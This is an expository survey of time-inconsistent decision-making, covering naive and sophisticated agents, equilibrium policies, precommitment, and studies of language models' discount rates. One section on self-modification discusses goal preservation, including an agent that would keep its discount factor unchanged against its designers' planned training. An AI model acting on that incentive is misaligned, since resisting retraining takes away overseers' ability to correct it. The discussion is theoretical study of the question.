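Even a weak bias can cause large losses. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure losses by a long-run standard that weights all periods equally. Suppose no reward or cost exceeds 100 and the bias factor is 0.99. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated agent loses at most about 1 compared with a consistent agent, but a naive agent can lose almost 200 through repeated delays. When rewards are immediate, the sophisticated agent can lose almost 200 and the naive agent at most about 1.

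An agent can take a prize in any of 500 weeks, and the prize grows by 1% a week, from 1 to about 143. With a bias factor of 0.99, the agent values next week's prize at 0.9999 times this week's, so it would rather take the prize now than wait one week. The sophisticated agent reasons that it would take the prize in week 499, so it would take it in week 498, and so on back to the first week, when it takes 1. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait until the end, but takes the prize in week 499, for about 142.

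#### Exceptions to the pattern

Foresight can either hurt or help when rewards are immediate. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one ticket, the sophisticated agent sees the first film. With two tickets, it skips the first film because it must then use both tickets on the other two, which give it 32. The naive agent uses its two tickets on the first two films and gets 17. Skipping the first film lets the sophisticated agent limit its later choices without paying anyone to enforce the limit.

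Foresight can also make a biased agent act earlier than a consistent one. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a paper over a weekend. The paper will be worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, and the sports broadcasts missed by writing are worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A consistent agent writes on Saturday. The sophisticated agent knows that on Saturday it would put the work off until Sunday, so it writes on Friday, and an observer who looked only for delay would find no sign of bias.

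### Partial awareness

Most people are probably between the two extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention someone who knows they will be biased in the future but underestimates how much. Economists often model this person with two numbers, the true bias factor and the one the person expects to have later. A naive agent expects a factor of 1, and a sophisticated agent expects the true one.

In the film example, the true factor is 0.5. An agent that expects a factor of 0.6 predicts that it would see the film worth 8 in week 3, since 0.6 × 13 is 7.8. It therefore reasons backward as the sophisticated agent does and sees the film worth 3 in week 1. An agent that expects 0.65 predicts that it would wait in week 3, since 0.65 × 13 is 8.45, so it behaves like the naive agent and sees the film worth 8. Partial awareness affects behavior here only if it changes the prediction about week 3.

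The report-writing example shows nearly the same jump. An agent that expects 0.6 loses 5, and one that expects 0.65 loses 13, although it has recognised 70% of its bias. An agent that expects a value between about 0.615 and 0.625 does better than either. It expects that if it waits, it will write the report in week 3 and lose 8. Even discounted by half, that is worse than losing 3 now, so it writes the report at once.

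Awareness may also change with experience. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) extend a model of naive agents to cover naivety that diminishes over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that procrastinators may learn about themselves, but doubt that they always apply what they learn. People can know that they usually underestimate how long projects take and still be too optimistic about the current one.

### Retraining a naive agent on its own behaviour

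*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies a procedure that turns naive plans into sophisticated ones. The agent faces the same stopping problem repeatedly. After each round, it sees what it would do at every step, assumes its future selves will do the same, and chooses its best action at each step accordingly. The procedure is a calculation, not an experiment with a trained system.

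Hu and Zhou prove that if the agent must stop by step T, counting from 0, its plan matches the sophisticated one after at most T − 1 rounds. The naive agent acts correctly at the last two steps, because it has no choice at step T and no later choice to mispredict at step T − 1. Each round corrects at least one more of the T − 1 earlier steps.

The films and the report have four dates, so T is 3 and two rounds are enough.

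| | Film seen | Loss from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | 8 | 13 |
| After one round | 5 | 3 |
| After two rounds (sophisticated) | 3 | 5 |

Each round of retraining makes the film agent worse off. The report agent does best after the first round, when it wrongly expects to delay until the deadline and so starts immediately. In the second round it learns that it would act in week 2, so it no longer starts immediately.

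These swings can continue for several rounds. In Hu and Zhou's model of immediate costs, each step of delay reduces the later reward by a fixed amount. Suppose the bias factor is 1/2, the task costs 10, each step of delay costs 3, and the deadline is step 11. The naive agent acts at step 11. After successive rounds it acts at steps 0, 7, 0 and finally 3, where it settles. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent has improved.

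Hu and Zhou propose measuring an agent's inconsistency by the number of rounds. They support this with the example of a gambler who misjudges probabilities and needs two rounds when the distortion is strong but one when it is weak. However, they also changed how the gambler values gains and losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distortion.

#### Problems without a last step

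Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, had used the same kind of repeated reasoning in continuous time. In one of their examples, quitting smoking becomes about 65% harder with each unit of time. To a smoker who discounts hyperbolically, quitting one unit later always seems about 18% easier than quitting now, so a naive smoker keeps planning to quit and never does.

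Huang and Nguyen-Huu prove that, under certain conditions, repeated reasoning leads an agent from a naive policy to an equilibrium policy. One condition is that the discount schedule has decreasing impatience, which means that an extra delay matters less the further away it is. The equilibrium the agent reaches can depend on its starting policy.

Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step window, which never stops in the stopping problem, doesn't meet this condition. Once it observes its own behaviour, it expects to get nothing by waiting, so it decides to stop at every step. After the next round, it expects its future self to stop one step later for a slightly larger reward, so it decides to wait at every step. It alternates between these two policies forever, because the problem has no last step from which correct predictions could spread to earlier steps.

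## Agents that bind their future selves

A sophisticated agent can plan around its later choices, and it can also precommit, which means acting now to remove or penalise options that a future self would otherwise choose. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning.

### A three-step game

Lattimore and Hutter analyse such an agent by treating its self at each step as a separate player. Each self chooses one action and values the resulting rewards by its own weights.

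In their example, the first self weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, respectively. It can stop for a reward of 4, or continue for a reward of 1 and leave the next choice to the second self. The second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 3, or accept 1 and receive 3 a step later.

| Outcome | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
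|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self likes the last outcome best but can't get it, because the second self would take the 3 at once. The first self can therefore choose only between 8 and 5, so it stops. A naive agent would continue, expecting 9, and end up with 5.

A device that forced the second self to wait would raise the first self's value from 8 to 9. The first self would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of its own utility, or half a unit of reward at step 1, for the device. The naive agent would gain 4 from the same device but would give up nothing for it, because it already expects to wait.

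### Equilibrium policies

In an equilibrium policy (in full, a subgame perfect equilibrium), no self would do better by its own weights if it changed only its own action. This must hold after every history, including those the policy never produces. In the three-step game, "stop, but take the 3 if step 2 is ever reached" is an equilibrium policy, but "continue, then wait" is not, because the second self would gain by taking the 3.

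When a task has a last step, backward induction finds such a policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one also exists in endless tasks, for every discount schedule, if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and far-off rewards eventually stop mattering to each self.

They prove this by setting all rewards after step n to zero, for each n, and using backward induction to find an equilibrium for the shortened task. This gives an infinite list of policies. There are only finitely many ways to act at step 1, so infinitely many policies on the list agree there. Of those, infinitely many also agree at step 2, and so on. These shared choices define a single policy for the endless task. If some self could gain by deviating from this policy, it could also gain in a shortened task with a large enough n, because the missing rewards would be worth almost nothing to it. That is impossible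 because the policies on the list are equilibria.

#### Two equilibria in the stopping problem

The construction can lead to more than one policy. In the stopping problem, where stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1), an agent with a two-step window has exactly two equilibrium policies, one that stops at every odd step and one that stops at every even step. Each self waits if it expects its successor to stop, because the reward will be slightly larger, and stops if it expects its successor to wait, because waiting would then give it no reward within its window.

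The two policies come from the shortened tasks. If rewards end at step n, the self at step n stops, the self at step n − 1 waits, and the self at step n − 2 stops. The solution therefore alternates between the odd and the even policy as n grows, and the proof can yield either. With a window of 100 steps, the same reasoning gives 100 equilibria, one for each first stopping step from 1 to 100.

The odd policy earns 1/2 and the even policy 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should choose the even policy because it moves first. But the second self could use the same argument to switch back to the odd policy, under which the agent stops at step 3 for 3/4. If every self could reselect the equilibrium this way, the agent would again postpone forever. An equilibrium policy solves the problem only if something also fixes which equilibrium the selves expect. Lattimore and Hutter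 call this question surprisingly understudied.

#### Behaviour that no single schedule explains

Some equilibrium policies are not the best policy for any consistent set of weights. To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter let chance send the agent into one of two versions of the three-step game. One is the original, and the other lowers the tempting reward from 3 to 1, so the self that faces it waits.

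The agent stops for 4 in the original game, where it can't rely on its successor. In the other version it continues and receives 1, 1 and 3. No single set of weights can produce both choices, because it would rank 4 against the sequence 1, 1, 3 the same way in both versions. The agent's choice depends on a reward it never collects. An observer who fitted one discount schedule to the agent's actions would therefore find them contradictory, even though every self acts correctly by its own weights.

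### Finding an equilibrium policy

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists but don't give a practical way to find one. Later researchers have looked for such a method, and their results depend heavily on whether the task has a last step.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, propose backward policy iteration, a method for tasks that end. Standard policy iteration repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, which works because an improvement at one step never makes an earlier step worse. With inconsistent weights, a later self may improve its own result while making an earlier self's worse. Backward policy iteration therefore works from the last step to the first and changes an action only if the self at that step strictly gains, given what later selves now do. It evaluates an action by taking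 the next self's value and correcting for the different weights that the two selves give to the rewards that follow.

Lesmana and Pun prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the method stops at an equilibrium policy after finitely many rounds. If the method checks every action at each step, one backward pass is enough. They also adapt it to learn from simulated experience and try it on an investment problem in which the inconsistency comes from a penalty on variance rather than from discounting.

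#### Discount factors that change with age

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies endless tasks in which every self discounts exponentially but the discount factor changes from step to step. If the factors approach a limit, the later selves usually agree on one best policy from some step T onward. The paper's algorithm assigns that policy to every self from T onward, then works backward from T to the first step. It can fail only when the limit is one of finitely many values at which two different policies tie.

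In one example, the first self has γ = 0.1 and all later selves have γ = 0.8. The best action in the starting state would be to stay if γ were always 0.1, and to move to a second state if γ were always 0.8. The first self does neither, because it predicts that if it stayed, its successor would move and earn nothing on that step. It can't control its successor directly, but it can choose where the successor starts. So it takes a reward of 4 and enters a third state, where the agent stays and earns 3 at every step.

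Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action can take exponential time. This is true even if γ changes only once, dropping to zero after step T. For a constant γ, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

The hardness result is less of an obstacle for most tasks than it sounds, because it relies on writing T in binary, where twenty digits can describe a change a million steps away. If the length of the description grows in proportion to T, the problem is no longer hard. An agent whose weights change after a few thousand steps can work backward through those steps. Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. If γ's limit is a known distance below 1, the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of steps γ takes to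 get close to that limit.

#### When repeated improvement goes in circles

When a problem has no final step, the usual method of repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy may never converge. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, add a small bonus for acting randomly, which turns abrupt switches between actions into gradual ones. They prove that an equilibrium exists with this bonus, even when there are infinitely many states and rewards are unbounded. Shrinking the bonus to zero yields an equilibrium of the original problem, in which the agent may choose actions at random.

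They also prove that policy iteration converges exponentially fast to the only equilibrium if the agent discounts steeply enough. Policy iteration can fail when discounting is weaker. They give the example of an agent that receives a penalty of 2 at every step until it leaves a bad state. The agent can leave at once for an extra penalty of 4, or take part of that penalty for a proportional chance of leaving. It weights a penalty n steps away by the average of 0.99ⁿ and 0.01ⁿ.

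If the agent assumes that its successors will stay, it expects future costs of about 50 and leaves immediately. In the next round of policy iteration, it assumes that its successors will leave immediately too. Staying for one more step then leads to future costs of only about 3, which is less than the extra 4 for leaving now, so it stays. Every self reasons in the same way, so the expected cost returns to about 50 and the policy alternates between leaving and staying for ever. In the only equilibrium, the agent leaves with a probability of slightly under one half at each step and expects a future cost of just under 4. Policy iteration moves away from this equilibrium even when it starts nearby.

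#### Learning an equilibrium from experience

The methods above mostly assume that the agent knows how its environment works. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, train neural networks to find an equilibrium by trial and error in continuous time. Their algorithm adds a correction to the reward to represent the disagreement between the agent's present and future selves. While the correction is fixed, the problem is time-consistent, and the algorithm improves the policy in small steps. It then recalculates the correction for the new policy and repeats.

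Guo and colleagues prove that the recalculation converges for a fixed policy, but not that the whole alternating process does. In an investment problem with a known solution, the learned policy closely matched the equilibrium after 10,000 training episodes, and the method was faster and more stable than one that used random policies. The test was favourable because the learned functions had the same mathematical form as the true solution.

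In their second problem, which is closer to discounting, an investor tracks a benchmark with non-exponential weights. The results again came close to the theoretical ones, but varied much more between training runs than with exponential weights. Time inconsistency makes learning less reliable even when an equilibrium exists and the algorithm can find it.

### Rewriting the later weights

An equilibrium policy takes the later selves' weights as given, but a program may be able to change them. If the first self in the three-step game could edit its successor, it would replace the weights 3 and 1 with its own weights for those dates, 1 and 2. The second self would then value taking the 3 at 3 and waiting at 7, so it would wait and the first self would get its 9.

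The same edit works for any schedule. By its own weights, a self does best when its successors carry out the plan it ranks highest, and they will if they share its weights for the remaining dates. The edit produces a fixed-date schedule, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent is consistent from then on. An inconsistent agent that understands its situation and can edit itself freely therefore has a reason to become consistent.

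In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems will usually try to preserve their goals, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a version of this claim in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent has no incentive to change its goals if it judges the future by its present goals and correctly predicts how a change would affect its behaviour.

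The agents in that model discount exponentially, so successive selves already agree. A hyperbolic agent has to change its program to preserve its present self's valuation, because the unchanged program measures every delay from a new starting point at each step.

#### What the agent turns into

The edited agent can be very different from the original. A hyperbolic agent that fixes its weights at the first step discounts like one that updates on its survival, so it becomes more patient as it ages, whereas its patience would never change without the edit.

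An agent with a two-step window has the opposite result. If it fixes its reward weights in the stopping problem, it stops at step 2 for a reward of 2/3, as its first self planned. But every reward from step 3 onward has a weight of zero, so the edit serves the first self and leaves the designer with an agent that has no goals after step 2.

An agent whose designers plan to raise its γ from 0.9 to 0.99 as it matures would keep its later selves at 0.9 if it could. Raising γ during training is a common technique, but this incentive could affect the agent's behaviour only if the agent understood its own training and could influence it.

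### The limits of commitment

Locks and penalties usually require the agent to give up some reward, and they usually aren't permanent, whereas the argument for self-modification assumes an edit that is permanent and requires no sacrifice. In the three-step game, the first self would give up at most half a unit of reward to force its successor to wait. By the second self's weights, breaking free gains 3 and a unit of reward at step 2 is worth 3, so it would give up as much as a full unit to break free. A lock that takes less than that to break is useless, and the first self, foreseeing this, wouldn't use it.

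Editing the weights avoids this conflict because the edited agent no longer prefers to break the commitment. But the edit could still be reversed, for example by restoring a backup or by further training that rewards the original schedule.

Lesmana and Pun prefer equilibrium policies to commitment partly because a plan fixed at the start may become unsuitable if the environment turns out differently from what the agent expected, especially over a long period. They also argue that an agent acting for a person should keep its plans open to re-evaluation.

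How serious this is depends on what the agent fixes. Suppose that in the three-step game the final reward of 3 fails to appear with probability p, and that the second self finds out before it chooses. A lock that forces the second self to wait is worth 9 − 6p to the first self, which beats stopping only if p is below 1/6. A second self with edited weights would take the available 3 if it learned that the final reward would not appear, so the edit is worth 9 − 4p and beats stopping whenever p is below 1/4. The edit does better because it leaves the second self free to respond to new information, which the lock prevents. But if the agent's model of the world omits the relevant possibility, Lesmana and Pun's objection still applies.

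#### Keeping to a plan without a lock

The philosopher Edward McClennen argues in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can sometimes avoid the drawbacks of locking in its future choices by being resolute. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it has adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise prefer to depart from it when the time comes.

The three-step game supports this view. If the first self can't trust the second to wait, it stops and gets 8, while the second gets 0. If it can trust the second, the first gets 9 and the second gets 6. Both selves get more, and neither needs a commitment device.

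At step 2, the first self has already continued, so the second self can no longer lose anything by taking the 3, which it values at 9. McClennen has to explain why it should settle for 6. If having made the plan changes what the second self prefers, resolve is a form of editing the weights. If its preferences stay the same, it acts against them by carrying out the plan, and the policy isn't an equilibrium. The first reading is more useful for a designed agent, because a designer can build in a disposition to carry out plans without settling whether it is rational.

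The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes another method, personal rules, in *Picoeconomics* (1992). A person following such a rule treats today's choice as a precedent for a series of similar ones. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 takes a reward of 1 now over 1.5 at the next step. But if the same choice comes up every second step and the agent decides on eight of them together, it waits, because always waiting is worth 2.04 and never waiting is worth 2.02. With seven choices it would still take the smaller rewards. Grouping does not change an exponential discounter's choices, because such an agent ranks the two rewards the same way in every pair.

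A personal rule is vulnerable to one-time exceptions. If the hyperbolic agent took the 1 now and followed the rule from the next choice on, it would get 2.29, which is more than it would get by always following the rule or never following it. The rule therefore works only if the agent expects one lapse to lead to others.

That expectation can be correct. In an endless series, a policy can have each self wait if all earlier selves waited and take the smaller reward otherwise. With enough weight on the later choices, this is an equilibrium policy, because a single lapse ends the waiting. If the agent knows which choice is the last, the rule is no longer an equilibrium. The last self takes the 1 because no later choice depends on what it does. The self before it then does the same, because waiting would not change what the last self does, and so on back to the first. Lesmana and Pun's method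 could not find such a rule, because it covers only tasks that end and policies that ignore the past.

### A learner that precommits

The agents described so far work out what their future selves will do. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) asked whether an agent could learn from experience to bind itself. They gave simulated agents an early choice between two paths. One led to a decision between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and the other led only to the larger, later reward.

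One study found that most learning models of hyperbolic discounting can't precommit, but a model made of many small learners can. Each learner has its own exponential discount factor, and the agent acts on the average of their values, as in the Atari agent that Fedus and colleagues later built.

The running example shows why the models differ. A simple learner with κ = 1 might halve the value of the next state at every step, since 1/2 is the hyperbolic weight at a delay of one. Repeated halving gives the exponential weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This learner prefers the reward of 1 to the later 1.5 however far away the two rewards are, so it never has a reason to avoid the choice.

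In the combined model, each small learner bases its values on the rewards that the agent later receives. If the agent always takes the smaller reward of 1 at the decision point, the learners all learn that the open path leads to that reward. Ten steps before the decision, their average value is 1/11, or 0.091, for the open path and 0.125 for the path that leads only to the reward of 1.5, so the agent takes the second path. It behaves like a sophisticated agent, although no part of it predicts a later self's reasoning.

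The amount of reward an agent would give up to bind itself depends on when it gets the offer. This amount, the difference in value between the two paths, is 0.034 ten steps ahead, rises to 0.05 at three or four, and falls to zero at one. It is lower at ten steps because the agent discounts both rewards more, and zero at one step because the agent already prefers the smaller reward. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulations, steeper discounters could be either more or less likely to precommit than patient ones, depending on how far ahead the offer came.

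Lesmana and Pun point out that nobody has established in what sense the policies learned by this kind of model are optimal. The agent also has to give in to temptation, or at least try both paths, before it can learn to avoid it, so the model offers no protection against a mistake the agent can make only once.

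## Time preferences of language models

Unlike Kurth-Nelson and Redish's learner, a language model has no built-in discount schedule for money or other outcomes described in text. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually set γ to 1, yet some models answer questions about money as if they discounted hyperbolically. Neither fact shows whether a model acting as an agent would abandon its own plans.

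### Delay in training

Developers apply reinforcement learning to text by treating each token as an action. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token, as *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) explains. In many setups, the model receives its only reward at that point, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Because every episode ends, the total reward stays finite without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the reward for a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would shrink to almost nothing. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that γ = 1 avoids penalising long answers relative to short ones.

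With γ = 1 and one final reward, a token's credit depends only on how much it changes the chance of success. *TPPO* (2026) derives this for a common family of training methods. A token that raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 60% should get the same credit at the start of the answer as near the end. These methods have another setting, λ, which is easy to mistake for a discount factor because it also gives less weight to more distant steps. It controls how much training relies on estimated values instead of actual results, and lowering it doesn't make an early reward worth more.

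Another popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a multi-turn version that gives every token in an attempt the same credit, no matter how long before the reward it came.

Language-model agents that act over many turns are often trained on a reward given at the end of the episode. *EPO* (2025) trained agents in two simulated environments without discounting (γ = 1), with a reward of 0 or 1 at the final turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) limited the number of turns and scored the whole episode at the end.

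This is a fixed-lifetime schedule, so the objective is time-consistent and nothing after the episode counts. Training can still produce behaviour that increases reward over longer periods, as Krueger and colleagues showed with learners whose γ was zero. The evidence on γ comes from published research and training frameworks, and companies may use other settings for their commercial models.

#### Exceptions

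With γ = 1 and no length penalty, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens receives the same reward as one of 100. Some developers therefore lower γ to save time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four models trained with and without discounting. On average, the discounted models were equally accurate and gave shorter answers. In further runs with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could make them less accurate.

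*GEM* (2025) tested discounting over turns with a game in which a model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and pushed the model towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. At γ = 0.9, winning in 6 turns is worth 1.9 times as much as winning in 12, while at γ = 1 both are worth the same. *GEM* notes that developers who use GRPO have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour.

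*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts from turn to turn, for models that use tools while they reason. The discounting is meant to make credit depend on the order of the turns.

The clearest sign of a shorter horizon in a model's behaviour comes from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which used separate discount factors (γ) for different rewards. A low γ worked well for a repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused it. With a lower γ for the correctness reward, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

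### Money now or money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. If that amount was $2,000 for a one-year delay, for example, the delay had a weight of 0.5.

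Mazeika and colleagues fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's discount weights and compared the average errors. The paper's main list of models runs from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted the data closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability and the exponential fit got worse. The paper shows the errors in graphs but doesn't state their values in the text, and it leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

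The conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future doesn't follow from the shape of their discount curves. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.016. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per month gives the same reward a weight of 0.55, and it gives future rewards more weight than the hyperbolic discounter does for delays of up to about 53 years.

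#### A larger set of questions

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. It tested 240 combinations of amount and delay and repeated each one 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the repetitions. It then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

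Discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single rate described most models well, with a reliability score of at least 0.80 out of 1 for all but Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 11.3%, was especially impatient over one month. This could indicate non-exponential discounting, but *EconEvals* notes that it also fits a model that accounts for the trouble of arranging a later payment.

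GPT-4o's rate was 6.7%, which seems to conflict with the hyperbolic curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for the same model. But the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart at such a low rate. After five years, the exponential weight is about 0.72 and the hyperbolic one 0.75. If GPT-4o had been this patient in Mazeika and colleagues' study, an exponential curve would have fitted well there too, so the model probably discounted much more steeply on their questions. The question format may explain the difference, since *EconEvals* asked the model to choose on someone else's behalf and to explain its reasoning.

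#### How stable the answers are

*EconEvals* tested one small change in wording, the addition of a name for the user. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied rate, and the names had no significant effect. Mazeika and colleagues tested models' general preferences, but not their discount curves, in seven languages and with several changes of phrasing.

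Larger changes to the questions give much less stable results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to answers in 217 settings, with delays of one month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question survey and found that models discounted less steeply than people. The models' discount rate κ was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference doesn't show that language models have become more patient.

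In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present but made one with 8 billion more patient.

They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, using 960 prompts. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the six-month option in 95% to 100% of these cases. A weaker model's choice of the later reward may therefore reveal little about its time preferences.

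*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum today or a larger one later. A consistent discounter should wait more often when the later sum is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

Instructions can also change a model's answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. This is useful in an assistant that should adapt to its user, but it makes it harder to attribute a discount rate to the model itself.

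### What the answers can show

A model that chooses $1,000 now receives no money, and its training rewarded something else, such as a correct answer. Using γ = 1 in training is therefore compatible with any discount curve for dollars in a prompt. The choice can also reflect knowledge of finance. Someone who can earn 5% a year should prefer $100 now to $103 in a year even if they are perfectly patient, because the $100 would grow to $105. The rates in *EconEvals* look much like ordinary interest rates and investment returns. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people choose, and may reproduce those patterns.

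Stated preferences may not carry over to behaviour either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to 15 standard preference tests with their choices in three games about sharing money and resources. The answers didn't consistently predict the choices. The preferences concerned fairness, other people and the environment, so the result is only indirect evidence about time preferences.

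The method separates two explanations for short-sighted play. One parameter measures how much the model discounts later consequences, and another gives the probability that the model looks only one step ahead on a given decision. Someone who fitted only a discount factor would mistake a failure to plan for impatience.

A job-search task comes closer to measuring time preferences in behaviour. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models accept a job offer or wait for a better one, and inferred a discount rate from their decisions. No coherent set of preferences could explain some of the responses. But a model can respond this way without ever making a plan and dropping it. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that present bias is hard to estimate precisely from a series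 of decisions even in people, because the usual methods don't capture preference reversals well.

#### One curve is not enough

Measuring a discount curve once gives the weights an agent uses at a single step, but Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is about how those weights change between steps. A hyperbolic curve therefore isn't enough to determine whether the agent restarts its discount schedule at each step, and so reverses its preferences, or updates its beliefs on having survived.

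If a model's answers depend only on the delays in the prompt, its discount schedule is sliding, and hyperbolic answers imply a preference reversal when someone asks again later in a new conversation. But an agent in the middle of a long task usually has its earlier messages or notes in its input, so it may follow a plan it has written down even if it would not choose that plan afresh.

### A test for plan reversal

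Economists usually test for time inconsistency by moving both options further into the future, as *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, measures present bias by comparing answers to questions that include an immediate payment with answers to similar questions in which both payments come later. The same questions would be easy to put to a language model, but answers collected in one sitting have the limitation that Frederick and colleagues noted in experiments with people.

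A direct test of time inconsistency would have to let time pass. An agent working on a task could choose between a bonus of 1 point at step 10 and 1.5 points at step 11. Its instructions would tell it to maximise its score and state a preference for early points. It would then work until step 10, learn nothing new about the bonuses, and choose again. Showing the agent its first choice in only some runs would help determine whether any consistency came from its preferences or from seeing what it chose before.

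The test also needs many runs, because language models answer partly at random. Suppose an agent picks the option it likes less 10% of the time. The table shows how often each pair of choices would occur for an agent that always prefers the larger bonus and for one whose preference reverses.

| First choice | Choice at step 10 | Steady preference | Reversed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Larger | 81% | 9% |
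| Larger | Smaller | 9% | 81% |
| Smaller | Larger | 9% | 1% |
| Smaller | Smaller | 1% | 9% |

The steady agent changes its choice in 18% of runs, switching to the smaller bonus as often as to the larger one. Hyperbolic time inconsistency would make it switch to the smaller bonus much more often than to the larger one.

The experimenter could also offer to make the first choice binding. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* proposes using a preference for commitment over flexibility to distinguish temptation from uncertainty about the future. An agent that expects to reverse its choice out of temptation has a reason to accept the offer, while one that is only unsure what will happen has a reason to keep its options open. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a naive agent, which doesn't foresee its reversal, also sees no need to commit.

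No published study appears to have tested whether a language-model agent's preferences change as rewards come closer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future work. Mazeika and colleagues came nearest when they asked models about their general preferences at ten points in a growing software-engineering log. GPT-4o mini's preferences hardly changed, but the options were not rewards that came closer as the log grew, so even a hyperbolic discounter would have had no reason to change its preferences.
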